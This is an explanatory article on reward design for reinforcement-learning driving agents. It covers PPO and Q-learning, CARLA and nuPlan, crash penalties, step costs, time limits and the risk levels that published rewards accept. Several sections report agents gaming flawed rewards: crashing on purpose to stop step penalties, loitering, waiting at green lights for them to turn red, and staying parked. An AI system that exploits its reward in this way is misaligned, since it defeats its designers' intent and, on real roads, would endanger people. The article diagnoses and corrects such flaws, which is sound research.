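# Reward design for driving and navigation agents: goal rewards, crash penalties and learned behaviour

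## How a reward signal becomes driving behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from numbers that score its actions. Engineers use it to train software that drives cars, guides robots through buildings or flies drones. They write a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the agent takes, and a learning algorithm searches for behaviour that collects high numbers, so the engineers don't have to specify when to brake or how far to turn the wheel. Choosing this function is called reward design. A modest change to it, such as a larger penalty for crashing or a few points for staying in lane, can leave the trained car parked at the kerb or make it crash more often.

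### The learning loop

In a simple example, a simulated car must cover a one-kilometre route through a town. Each time step lasts one second, although real simulators use shorter steps. At every step the agent receives an observation, which might include the car's speed and the positions of the lane and nearby vehicles. It responds with an action, which consists of a steering angle and an amount of throttle or brake. The simulator works out where everything has moved, the reward function turns the outcome into a single number, and the next step begins.

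An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network whose weights are random at the start of training, so the car moves erratically at first. Each attempt at the route is called an episode. It ends when the car reaches a terminal state, such as arrival or a collision, after which the agent can earn no more reward.

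The return is the sum of rewards over the episode. Most algorithms also multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose the reward is one point for each percent of the route, and the car covers one percent a second. A completed route returns 100 points without discounting and 63.4 with γ = 0.99 per second. With the same discounting, a car that crashes after 40 seconds gets 33.1, even without a crash penalty, because it earns nothing after the crash. Discounting also favours speed, since completing the route at half the pace returns only 43.3. For this reason, the driving agent *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) has no speed bonus in its reward.

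The value function V gives the return the agent can expect from a given state onwards if it keeps to its present policy. V is high on an open road halfway along the route and low two seconds from a wall. Training is meant to increase J(π), the expected return of a whole policy π. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) explains that J ranks all possible policies, and that a different reward function will usually rank them differently.

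### How the numbers change the policy

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is the most used of the methods that adjust the policy directly. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, call it the dominant algorithm of its class in driving research. PPO first lets the car drive for a while under its current policy and records every step. It then asks of each action whether things went better or worse than expected. In its simplest form this difference, the advantage, is

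A = r + γV(next state) − V(current state).

Suppose the car is closing on a slow lorry in a state worth 40 points. It accelerates, earns 1 point for progress, and ends up just behind the lorry's bumper, in a state worth 30. The advantage is 1 + 0.99 × 30 − 40 = −9.3. If it had braked, earned half a point and reached a state worth 40.5, the advantage would have been about +0.6. PPO adjusts the network's weights to make accelerating less likely in such states and braking more likely.

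A single batch of driving is weak evidence, so PPO limits how far it moves the policy at once. With ρ for the new probability of an action divided by the old one, it maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where ε is typically 0.1 or 0.2. If an action with positive advantage had a probability of 0.10 and ε is 0.2, the formula offers no further gain once the probability passes 0.12. The algorithm then throws the batch away, collects a new one with the changed policy, and repeats this over millions of steps.

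Q-learning takes another path. It estimates Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, and the agent then picks the action with the highest estimate. After each step the algorithm moves the estimate towards

r + γ × max Q(next state, any action),

or towards r alone if the step ended the episode. A crash penalty thus lowers the estimate for the last action before impact. Earlier estimates fall in later updates, but only for actions leading to states from which no good action remains; if braking would still save the car, the maximum picks that out. The deep Q-network, or DQN, stores these estimates in a neural network, trains it on random samples from a memory of past steps, and has the agent try a random action now and then. Since it compares actions one by one, designers must chop steering and throttle into a finite menu, and Delavari and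 colleagues found menus of up to 190 entries.

Both updates use observations, actions, rewards and the algorithm's own estimates. They take account of the traffic code, the passengers and the designer's intention only as far as the reward function expresses these as numbers. Even then, the agent's behaviour may match the reward only on familiar roads. In new situations, the agent may competently pursue a goal that matched the reward only in training, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

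### Simulators

An untrained policy crashes constantly, so nearly all of this practice takes place in simulation. CARLA is an open-source simulator built on a video-game engine, with towns, weather, traffic and sensors. Its public leaderboard uses two measures that are common in this field. Route completion is the percentage of the route covered, and the driving score multiplies route completion by a factor that shrinks with each infraction.

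nuPlan starts from recordings of real traffic. The tested software takes over one car for 15 seconds and receives a score from 0 to 100 for progress, safety margins, speed-limit compliance and comfort, with zero for a collision or another grave fault. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or react through a simple car-following model. The choice matters. When Jaeger and colleagues replayed the human drivers' own paths, they scored 93.5 against recorded traffic and 80.3 against reacting traffic, because the replayed car could not respond to vehicles that now behaved differently. Waymax, which researchers at Waymo released in 2023, similarly builds its scenes from that company's driving data.

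### The usual parts of a driving reward

Most published driving rewards are weighted sums that, for example, add points for speed and subtract points for leaving the lane or crashing. Delavari and colleagues surveyed around 100 papers that use CARLA and listed which papers include each kind of reward term. The figures below come from counting those entries and are approximate.

| Part of the reward | What it pays or charges for | Papers, of about 100 |
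|---|---|---|
| Crash penalty | Any collision | 72 |
| Speed | Keeping to a desired speed | 59 |
| Lane position | Distance from the lane centre or planned path | 38 |
| Heading | Pointing along the lane or at the next waypoint | 31 |
| Goal bonus | Reaching the destination | 26 |
| Comfort: steering | Large or abrupt steering | 21 |
| Progress | Movement towards the destination | 14 |
| Comfort: braking | Hard or needless braking | 5 |
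| Comfort: jerk | Rapid changes in acceleration or steering | 4 |
| Step cost | Each time step that passes | Only among miscellaneous terms |

About ten of the papers without a crash penalty still end the episode on collision, so the agent loses its future reward. More surprisingly, designers seldom reward the agent for reaching its goal or making progress. A speed term appears in more than twice as many papers as a goal bonus and in four times as many as a progress term.

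Reward functions often use speed as a stand-in for progress. A goal bonus arrives only at the end of a long drive, so an untrained agent may never receive it, whereas speed gives a reward at every step. But a car can earn a speed reward while driving away from its destination, as Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) point out in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*. They recommend measuring distance along the route instead. Safety terms involve a similar choice between a rare signal and a frequent one. The simplest applies a fixed penalty on impact and treats a near miss like a clean drive. Others apply a continuous penalty once the time to collision, the seconds left before impact at present speeds, falls below a threshold. Comfort is the most neglected objective in their review, and nine publications leave it out altogether.

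### True reward, shaping reward and metric

The table contains two kinds of reward term. Crash penalties and goal bonuses belong to the true reward, which measures the outcomes the designer wants. A reward for staying near the lane centre is reward shaping, extra reward meant to make learning faster by guiding the agent towards those outcomes. The guidance is sometimes wrong, as when a cyclist wobbles at the edge of the lane. The agent receives only the sum of the terms, so it cannot tell the two kinds apart.

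The metric evaluates the trained driver, using a measure such as CARLA's driving score or the share of routes completed without a crash. It need not be used in training. For the car on its one-kilometre route, the true reward might be route completion minus a collision penalty, the shaping reward might be half a point per second for good lane position, and the metric might be the driving score over a set of test routes.

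Published work often fails to separate the true reward from shaping, which is extra reward added to guide learning. Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and found that 13 clearly used shaping and two more arguably did. Their examples include rewards for steering straight at all times and penalties for changing lanes. They recommend writing the true reward and the shaping reward as separate functions, reporting the return under each, and making the true return equal to the main metric where possible. A few forms of shaping, including potential-based shaping, are proven to leave the best policy unchanged, but a hand-picked bonus may change it.

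Evaluation can also hide the difference. Counted the same way as above, 54 papers in the CARLA survey report average reward as a measure of the trained agent, 44 report success rate and 35 report collision rate. Average reward is a fair check that training is working, but it is circular as evidence of good driving, because a flawed reward function gives high scores to the behaviour it wrongly encourages.

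### A bad reward function or a badly optimised one

A trained car may drive poorly because its reward function is flawed, or because the learning algorithm failed to find the behaviour that the reward function ranks highest. The two faults look alike to someone watching the car, but they need different fixes.

Arithmetic can sometimes show whether the reward or the optimisation is at fault. Suppose the car on the one-kilometre route earns one point per percent of the route plus half a point per second for lane position, without discounting. Driving to the end takes 100 seconds and earns 150 points. If the episode may last 400 seconds, a car parked in its lane the whole time earns 200, and a car that crawls along and arrives just before the limit earns about 300. Crawling is therefore the best policy under this reward function, and a stronger algorithm would only find it more reliably. Without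 the lane points, a parked car earns nothing and any car that completes the route earns 100. If the car still stays parked, the optimisation is at fault, because it has missed a better policy.

Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach, an earlier PPO agent for CARLA, with different training settings but the same reward function, which adds up terms for speed, position and heading. With its original settings, Roach reached a driving score of 22. A 25-fold increase in the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, reduced the score to 2 with the other settings unchanged. A full set of settings from work on Atari games raised it to 33.

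They then compared that reward with a much simpler one of their own:

reward = (percent of route covered in this step) × (penalty factors) − T

The penalty factors lie between 0 and 1 and fall below 1 for lesser faults such as speeding. A collision ends the episode, and T is a final deduction of 1 point for collisions and running red lights. Agents were trained with both rewards at two mini-batch sizes, the number of recorded steps that PPO averages over for each update. The figures are driving scores averaged over five training runs.

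| Reward function | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach, many added terms | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL, route completion only | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

Results from the smaller batch size alone would have suggested that the simple reward was the worse design. At the larger size, cars trained with the Roach reward stood still on many routes, collecting points for position and heading but not for speed. Jaeger and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, a policy that small changes make worse although a far better one exists. They hypothesise that larger batches reduce the randomness that would otherwise help PPO escape. The optimiser failed to find the better policy, but the reward function created the local optimum. With about 300 million training steps and even larger batches, the simple reward reached 64.

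### Reinforcement learning in driving in 2026

The CaRL agent drove with perfect knowledge of its surroundings, and its developers left transfer to real cars for later work. In 2025 it still trailed the best hand-written planners, scoring 64 to their 73 in CARLA and 91.3 to their 92.8 on nuPlan with recorded traffic. The gap on nuPlan has since closed. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) reports training a PPO agent in interactive worlds built from real driving logs, then teaching a camera-only system to copy it. The PPO agent, helped by a search over actions at test time, averaged 93.57 across three nuPlan test sets and beat the replayed human drivers on each.

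Other teams train without recorded driving. In *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues describe agents that learn by driving among copies of themselves on CARLA maps, at up to 10.5 million simulated agent steps a second. They claim to match DriveZero's benchmark performance. NVIDIA uses reinforcement learning at a later stage, to refine Alpamayo 2 Super, an open 34-billion-parameter model that turns camera images into a planned path. In simulated drives through 913 reconstructed scenes, the company found collisions and close encounters that tests against fixed recordings had missed. According to Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis*, NVIDIA has also released AlpaGym, an open-source environment for this kind of training.

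All of these results come from simulation, but Momenta, a Chinese supplier of driving software, has cars on public roads. Its chief executive, Cao Xudong, names reinforcement learning as one of three layers of its training, alongside pre-training and simulation. *给无人驾驶造“火箭”，物理AI第一股毛利大涨75%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that more than 1.1 million production cars carry Momenta's system. That figure includes every car with the company's software, however its models were trained, so it is only an upper limit on the number driven by a policy shaped by reward.

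## Goal bonuses, step rewards and the end of the episode

Some designers leave out the crash penalty and rely on the end of the episode to punish a collision. This works if the car would have earned points for every further step, because it loses all of those points by crashing. But if every further step subtracts points, a crash stops the losses, and the agent may learn to crash on purpose.

### What an ending is worth

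Suppose the agent receives the same reward r at every step, for ever. The value V of continuing consists of the next reward plus the same value again, one step later:

V = r + γV, so V = r / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, continuing is worth 10 points if r = +0.1 and −10 if r = −0.1. Ending the episode with a reward of E improves the return only if E is greater than the value of continuing. A crash with a penalty of 1 (E = −1) therefore leaves the agent 11 points worse off in the first case and 9 points better off in the second.

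Arriving at the goal ends the episode, just as crashing does, so the car receives no further step rewards or penalties. A step reward meant to encourage the car, or a step penalty meant to hurry it, therefore changes how bad crashing is and how good arriving is compared with continuing to drive.

Some simulators make E explicit. MetaDrive, an open-source driving simulator, switches off its progress and speed rewards at the end of an episode, according to its *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*. It then gives a single reward, with separate values for success, leaving the road, hitting a vehicle and hitting an object. The designer still has to compare that reward with what the car could have collected by staying on the road.

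### Crashing on purpose

Suppose the goal is 50 steps away and pays 10 points, each step costs 0.1, and there is no discounting. A failed attempt lasts 200 steps, until the time limit. An immediate crash costs 1 point in all. The possible returns are:

- success: 10 − 50 × 0.1 = 5
- failure: −200 × 0.1 = −20
- immediate crash: −1

If p is the chance of success, trying to reach the goal returns 5p − 20(1 − p) = 25p − 20 on average. This exceeds the −1 for steering into the nearest wall only when p is above 0.76, so a car that would reach the goal in three attempts out of four still gets a higher average return by crashing.

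A skilled driver would clear that threshold easily, so crashing is not the best policy under this reward function. But an untrained policy almost never reaches the goal, and its attempts return about −20. The first improvement it can learn is to crash, which raises its return by 19 points. Once it crashes at every start, it gathers no more experience of the road to the goal.

The threshold depends on the numbers chosen for the example. If failed attempts stop after 100 steps, a failure loses only 10 points and the threshold drops to 60%. Raising the goal bonus to 30 instead lowers it to about 42%, and a larger crash penalty would also lower it. Without the step penalty, an attempt returns at least zero, so crashing is never the better choice.

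The developer 7174andy describes the same problem in *reward redesign*, a personal project page, with a larger gap between the step penalties and the crash penalty. The car drove in SUMO, a traffic simulator, and all three parts of its reward were zero or negative. SUMO's own safety checks hid the flaw when they were on, because SUMO did much of the driving and a car that always accelerated scored about as well as a careful one. With the checks off, the agent lost about 0.5 points per step, in episodes of up to 5,000 steps, and only 1 point for a collision. By crashing at step 100, it avoided losing more than 2,400 points, and it learned to collide early. This is one developer's account of one project, but the arithmetic is easy to confirm. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, an endless run of such steps is worth −50, compared with −1 for a collision.

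Farama, the foundation that maintains the highway-env collection of driving tasks, forbids negative rewards for this reason. Its documentation warns that if an agent can't find a satisfactory way to drive, negative rewards may lead it to end the episode early by causing a collision. The software therefore rescales rewards to lie between 0 and 1. The default settings in Farama's *Highway* list a collision reward of −1, which the code uses as the lower end of the scale before rescaling. An ordinary step sums to zero or more before rescaling, so it comes out positive. A car that crashes 10 seconds into the 40-second episode loses 30 seconds of these rewards.

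The same documentation justifies the rescaling by saying that the best policy does not change when the designer multiplies all rewards by a constant or adds a constant to them. This is true of multiplying by a positive constant, but adding a constant is sure to preserve the best policy only if the agent cannot affect how long the episode lasts. In the worked example, adding 0.1 to every step cancels the step cost, so an untrained car that got more reward by crashing now gets more by trying for the goal. If such a shift made no difference, there would be no reason to forbid negative rewards.

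### Loitering

Now let each step pay 0.1 points, with γ = 0.99. A car that drives around for ever collects 10 points. A car that arrives after n steps collects its step rewards up to that point and then the goal bonus B, so its return is

10(1 − γⁿ) + γⁿB = 10 + γⁿ(B − 10).

Reaching the goal returns more than the 10 points from loitering only if the goal bonus B is more than 10, however far away the goal is. With a bonus of 5 and the goal 50 steps away, arriving returns about 7.0 points, so the agent does better by loitering. With a bonus of 20 at the same distance, arriving returns about 16.1 points.

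The threshold rises sharply with the discount factor. At γ = 0.999, loitering is worth 100 points instead of 10, so an engineer who raises γ to make the agent plan further ahead may need a goal bonus ten times as large. If the episode has a time limit, B is below 10 and the agent can tell when time will run out, its best plan is to loiter until the last moment and then arrive, which collects nearly all the step rewards and the bonus. The car on the one-kilometre route crawled for the same reason.

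Jaeger and colleagues found a version of this in Roach, the older CARLA agent. Its reward function calculates a desired speed at each moment and rewards the car for matching it. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward with no risk of a collision. CARLA's lights stay red for long periods and turn green only briefly. After about 2 million training steps, one agent had learned to wait at a green light until it turned red again. In many training runs the agent eventually stopped doing this, but traces of the habit remained. A fully trained car slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached a green light and sped up to 5 once it was through. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that it slowed so that the light might turn red before it arrived.

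Their own reward function closes this loophole by offering a fixed total of 100 points for the route and none for waiting. They also end the episode if the car stays at or below 0.1 metres per second for more than 90 seconds. Ending the episode this way deducts no points, but the car can no longer earn the points for the rest of the route.

### The 4×3 grid world

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* has a small example that covers the whole range of step rewards. The agent moves through a grid four cells wide and three high, with one blocked cell in the middle row. The top right cell is an exit worth +1. The cell directly below it is an exit worth −1. Each move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and slips to either side with probability 0.1 each, and an agent that hits a wall stays where it is. There is no discounting. The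 fourth edition (2020) gives these ranges for the reward r on each ordinary step:

| Step reward r | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6497 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is the bad one |
| −0.7311 to −0.4526 | Take the shortest route to the good exit from most cells, but go straight into the bad exit from the bottom right corner |
| −0.0274 to 0 | Take no risks near the bad exit |
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits for ever |

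Other policies fill the gaps between these ranges.

The first row shows the deliberate crash again. From the cell just left of the bad exit, the bad exit is one move away and the good exit is two. If moves never slipped, going to the bad exit would return r − 1 and going to the good one 2r + 1, so the bad exit would be the better choice whenever r was below −2. Slips further reduce the expected return of the longer route, which raises the threshold to about −1.65.

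In the third row, the step penalty is so small that the agent in the same cell pushes against the blocked cell beside it until a slip carries it up or down. This takes five tries on average, which lose it a total of 0.1 points at r = −0.02. Moving up directly would be quicker, but would carry a 10% chance of slipping into the bad exit. In the last row, the agent loiters because, without discounting, even the smallest positive step reward eventually adds up to more than the reward at any exit.

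The two exits are worth +1 and −1 throughout. Changing only the step penalty shifts the agent's behaviour from extreme caution to deliberately entering the −1 exit.

### Discounting and step costs as time pressure

Designers usually want the car to arrive soon, and a goal bonus combined with a discount factor already provides some urgency. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of B = 10 is worth 6.1 points to a car 50 steps away, 3.7 points at 100 steps and 1.3 at 200. For a car n steps from the goal, one step of delay reduces that value by (1 − γ)γⁿB. The reduction is 0.1 points right next to the goal, the same as the step penalty in the crash example, but 0.06 at 50 steps and only 0.013 at 200.

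The main advantage of a step penalty is that it gives the agent the same incentive to finish sooner at every distance from the goal. Its drawback is that the penalties can add up until trying to reach the goal has a lower return than crashing. Discounting alone cannot cause this, because it shrinks a positive goal bonus towards zero but never below it. If there are no other negative rewards, trying for the goal is therefore never worse than a crash with zero reward.

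But discounting also shrinks penalties. A 1-point penalty for a crash 200 steps ahead counts as only 0.13 points in the current decision, so an agent can gain by delaying a collision it should prevent. Bonuses for reaching distant goals shrink too. CaRL makes ten decisions a second with γ = 0.99. At its average test speed of 16.4 km/h, a one-kilometre route takes about 220 seconds, or 2,200 decisions. At the start of that route, a bonus of 10 for reaching the end would be worth less than a hundred-millionth of a point. CaRL avoids this problem by rewarding each stretch of road as the car covers it.

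### Running out of time

Most training episodes have a time limit, and a car that runs out of time has neither crashed nor arrived. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues examined how a learning algorithm should treat this outcome, and they distinguish two situations.

Sometimes the deadline is part of the task, as when a delivery has to arrive within ten minutes. The agent then needs to observe the time remaining, because it affects what the agent should do. In one published example, a car stuck behind a slow queue can either wait or attempt a dangerous overtaking manoeuvre. The best policy waits while there is plenty of time and overtakes when little is left, but an agent that can't observe the time can't tell these situations apart.

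More often, engineers cut episodes short so that the agent practises from many starting points, although the task itself would have gone on. The algorithm should not treat such a cutoff as a terminal state. Q-learning should move its estimate towards r alone only when the task really ends, and towards r + γV(last state) at a cutoff, as if the drive had continued. Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping.

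A simple case shows the size of the error. Suppose a car earns 0.1 points a step with γ = 0.99, every stretch of road looks the same to it, and a limit stops each episode after 100 steps. The true value of carrying on is 10. If the algorithm treats the cutoff as a real ending, one update in a hundred says that nothing follows, and the estimate settles where

V = 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V,

which is about 5.0. The car has driven safely throughout, yet half the value of safe driving has disappeared from the estimate. A crash then appears to forfeit 5 points instead of 10. With a step cost, the mistake works the other way and makes aimless driving look half as expensive as it is.

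Gymnasium, a widely used programming interface for reinforcement learning, therefore reports the two kinds of ending separately, as "terminated" and "truncated". In Jaeger and colleagues' rebuilt version of Think2Drive, an earlier CARLA agent, a collision terminates the episode, while 100 seconds of standing still only truncates it. Truncation leaves the estimated value of staying parked intact, whereas the 90-second rule in CaRL's own reward terminates the episode, so any later rewards count as zero.

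During training, CaRL's value network receives the time left before a timeout and before the 90-second rule applies, but its policy network does not. Adding these and a few similar inputs made no measurable difference to the driving score, which was 42 ± 4 without them and 41 ± 3 with them.

### After a collision and after the goal

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, trained simulated drivers to serve as traffic in tests of autonomous vehicles. Each scene comes from Waymo's recordings, lasts 9 seconds (91 steps), and contains up to 64 cars that share one policy. A car receives 1 point for coming within two metres of its goal and loses 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. There is no step reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

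The episode continues after a collision, so the car can still reach its goal and can incur further penalties on the way. The simulator removes a car when it reaches its goal, because it is unclear what the car should do next. There is no step reward, so a removed car loses no reward, and it can't incur any more penalties. After training, 99.8% of cars reached their goals in 10,000 unseen scenes, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. These figures include many parked cars that start next to their goals. In the training scenes, the results for all cars were similar, and excluding these parked cars changed the figures to 99.4%, 0.5% and 0.6%.

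The simulator, GPUDrive, offers three ways to handle a collision, and an appendix to the paper compares them:

| After a collision | Advantage | Difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| The car continues | It experiences a wide range of situations | Estimated values can become too pessimistic; the car sees many useless situations |
| The car stops where it is | Closest to a real crash | Other cars must learn to drive around it |
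| The simulator removes the car | Simple, and needs no penalty | Later parts of a scene are hard to reach; early in training most cars vanish within ten steps, and the constant restarts slow the simulation |

The pessimism in the first row can produce a car that does not move. A car that acts at random hits things far more often than it reaches its goal, so penalties dominate its early experience. PPO makes the actions that led to those penalties, including acceleration, less likely, and the car may learn to stay still on the road. Cornelisse and colleagues recommend enough random exploration for the car to also reach some goals early on. Removal avoids this problem because it needs no negative rewards. Most early episodes return zero, so the first accidental arrival stands out. The appendix supports these claims with reasoning but no measurements, so it does not show which option produces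 the safest drivers.

With these reward weights, letting cars continue after a collision can make colliding worthwhile. If a car can reach its goal right away only by scraping past another vehicle, and the simulator penalises the contact once, scraping past just before arriving gives it about 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 points. Waiting for a gap is better if the car can still arrive before the 91-step episode ends, because discounting takes about 138 steps to reduce the goal reward to 0.25. But a car that would run out of time gets nothing for waiting, so it does better by scraping past. If the simulator removed cars on impact, the collision would forfeit the goal and never be worthwhile.

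This fits one of the failures that Cornelisse and colleagues observed. Cars collided and left the road more often in scenes with distant goals, where they tried to squeeze past others before time ran out. They could not observe the time, so they could not limit this behaviour to the moments when it was needed.

In nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues faced the opposite problem, an episode that goes on after the car has finished. The 15-second scenes run on even if the car completes its route in 10. A car that had finished had nothing left to earn and little reason to avoid a crash. In training, PPO produced aggressive drivers that went for quick progress and paid less attention to collisions. Jaeger and colleagues added a survival bonus:

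new reward = (1 − s) × old reward + s × 100 / N,

where N is the number of steps in the scene, 150, and s is 0.6. Each step that the car survives is therefore worth 0.4 points. A flawless drive still earns 100 points, of which 60 now come from survival and 40 from the route. Before the change, a crash after the finish cost a single point. With the bonus, a car that finishes after 10 seconds and then crashes loses another 50 × 0.4 = 20 points.

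A car that survived the whole scene without moving would keep 60 points. This gives it only a weak incentive to loiter in nuPlan, because the scene continues after the car reaches the end of the route, so it can collect points both for surviving and for progress along the route. In CARLA, arrival ends the episode, so with the same bonus a car that finished the route would give up any later survival points. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.4 points per step that continued forever would have a discounted value of 40 points.

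### A crash penalty of zero

If ending the episode is itself a punishment, a designer might try to do without the crash penalty. In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in CARLA for a different reason. Their reward uses vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, to judge how dangerous a scene looks during training, and they wanted to find out whether an agent could learn to avoid collisions from these judgements alone.

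Huang and colleagues give the agent a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, the product of four scores for speed, lane position, heading and stability. The desired speed falls as the scene looks more dangerous. A collision normally also brings a large penalty, but for the test they set it to zero. Hitting another vehicle still ended the episode, but hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcycle did not.

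They compared their method with two others. ChatScene-PPO penalises abrupt acceleration and steering and adds a constant reward to each step. VLM-RL, their own earlier method, compares the scene with two fixed sentences, one describing a clear road and the other a collision between two cars. The figures are averages over three runs, taken at the end of training.

| Method | Episodes with a vehicle collision | Episodes with a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcycle | Total collisions of the second kind in training |
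|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene-PPO | 81% ± 10 | 33% ± 9 | 556 ± 11 |
| VLM-RL | 17% ± 6 | 34% ± 5 | 608 ± 35 |
| DriveVLM-RL | 23% ± 5 | 27% ± 3 | 476 ± 176 |

Even without an explicit penalty, the agent in DriveVLM-RL had two incentives to avoid hitting other vehicles. Huang and colleagues' conclusion that it learned to avoid collisions without any penalty signal therefore goes too far for vehicles. A car that hit another vehicle lost every reward it could have earned afterwards, up to 1 point a step. With a discount factor of 0.99, for instance, that could amount to 100 points. DriveVLM-RL also uses VLM-RL's two sentences, so its step reward falls when the scene resembles a collision between cars.

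Losing future rewards was evidently not enough by itself to make a driver safe. ChatScene-PPO's episodes also ended when it collided with a vehicle, yet this happened in four out of five episodes. However, it uses a different learning algorithm from the other two, so the reward may not account for the whole gap.

The collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles are the better test of the vision-language models' judgements, because they carried no penalty and did not end the episode. DriveVLM-RL had the fewest, but it still hit at least one such road user in more than a quarter of its episodes, and its total varied widely between runs. The judgements seem to have helped somewhat, but they were far from an adequate substitute for penalising a collision or ending the episode.

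On ten test routes, the version without a penalty completed 50% ± 10, compared with 57% ± 15 for the version with one. Three runs of each are too few to tell whether the difference is real. When the car without a penalty hit something, it averaged 0.7 km/h, compared with about 4 km/h or more for the two rival methods, which suggests it had usually braked first.

TIRL-SAC, one of the rewards with which Huang and colleagues retrained agents for their main comparison, subtracts 1 point for a collision and gives 0 otherwise. The car covered an average of 14 metres per episode in training and 1.5 metres on the test routes, none of which it completed. The simulator ends the episode when a car stays below 1 km/h for 90 seconds, but under TIRL-SAC this gives the car no incentive to move, because it has no later rewards to lose and ending the episode prevents any later collision. The same rule does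 deter standing still when a car can receive up to 1 point a step, because it loses those rewards when the episode ends.

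## How large the crash penalty should be

Knox and colleagues test a crash penalty by comparing two cars. One drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and the other never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car, so a reward function should give it the higher return. They found nine published reward functions described in enough detail for this comparison, and seven gave the higher return to the car that crashed.

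### Crashing halfway or staying parked

The comparison ignores discounting and assumes that the first car makes no mistakes before the collision. The parked car stays where it is until time runs out. Knox and colleagues assume a route length of one kilometre where a publication gives too little detail to estimate it. The table lists the returns for seven of the nine reward functions and adds the return of a successful drive.

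| Task | Main source of points | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA town, 2017 | Distance covered | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CARLA town, 2018 | Speed | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| CARLA roundabout, 2019 | Speed | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| CARLA town, 2020 | Distance from other cars | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
| CARLA town, 2020 | Matching a desired speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Crossing a junction, 2018 | Reaching the goal | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
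| Driving through a crowd, 2019 | None, only costs | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

The two missing reward functions, one for a highway and one for a racing game, also score the crash higher, although a racing game doesn't have to meet the safety standards of a real road.

The last row is for a method called LeTS-Drive. The journal article gives its crash return as −515.71, which omits the part of the penalty that grows with speed. The full formula gives about −2,342, and this value reproduces the article's other results for LeTS-Drive.

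Most of these reward functions fail because points for speed or distance build up throughout the drive, while the crash penalty comes only once. In the roundabout task, a car at the best speed earns about 5 points every tenth of a second, so the 10-point collision penalty equals what it earns in two tenths of a second. In the 2017 reward, a metre of progress earns 1 point and the penalty for the worst possible collision damage is 0.00002 points. The first of the two 2020 rewards has a different fault. A stationary car loses almost 17 points a second for missing its desired speed, so it loses about as many points by standing still for three seconds as it would in a collision.

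All nine reward functions still give the highest return to the successful drive. A car that crashes halfway round the roundabout loses the more than 600 points it would have earned on the rest of the route, which is a strong incentive to avoid the collision. But this incentive shrinks as the car approaches its destination, and in the last few metres the penalty is almost the only deterrent left. The reward also wrongly favours driving dangerously when the only real alternative is not driving.

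### The indifference point

A reward function can pass this test and still be far too lenient, because the test compares parking only with a certain crash. Knox and colleagues therefore also calculate how much risk a reward function accepts. Suppose a car completes its route with probability p and crashes halfway with probability 1 − p. Driving and parking have the same expected return when

G(idle) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

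which gives

p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash)).

The crash rate at this value, 1 − p, is the indifference point. A car gets a higher return by driving if it crashes less often than this, and by staying parked if it crashes more often. The seven reward functions that favour the crash have no indifference point, because under them even a drive certain to end in a collision returns more than parking.

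Routes differ in length, so a crash rate per trip is hard to compare with human driving. At the indifference point, the car completes p/(1 − p) routes for every crash, and the crashed drive adds another half. The distance is therefore

km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length.

The junction reward in the table, which Isele and colleagues published in 2018, makes a good worked example. The car loses 0.01 points at each step of 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a crash and earns 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume a crossing of about 20 metres that takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps. The time limit is 20 seconds, or 100 steps. The returns are:

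- success: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- crash halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
- parked: −100 × 0.01 = −1

This gives p = 9.1 / 10.9 = 0.835, so a car that crashes on 16% of its crossings still gets a higher return by driving than by staying parked. That crash rate amounts to one collision every 0.11 km.

The time limit affects this result because it determines the total penalty for staying parked. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds at junctions where the car's view was blocked. With the other numbers unchanged, parking there returns −3, p falls to 0.65, and the accepted crash rate rises to 35%. The reward therefore allows a higher crash rate at blind junctions, where a careful driver would take more time.

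The strictest of the nine reward functions, LeTS-Drive's, allows one collision every 1.02 km. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the collision rate of a drunk teenage driver. They took the rate of police-reported collisions among American drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplied it by 37 to represent driving over the legal alcohol limit, which gives roughly one collision every 2,000 km. All nine reward functions allow more frequent collisions than that, and even LeTS-Drive's allows them about 2,000 times as often. The comparison is rough because police reports miss many minor bumps that a simulator would count, but under-reporting is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

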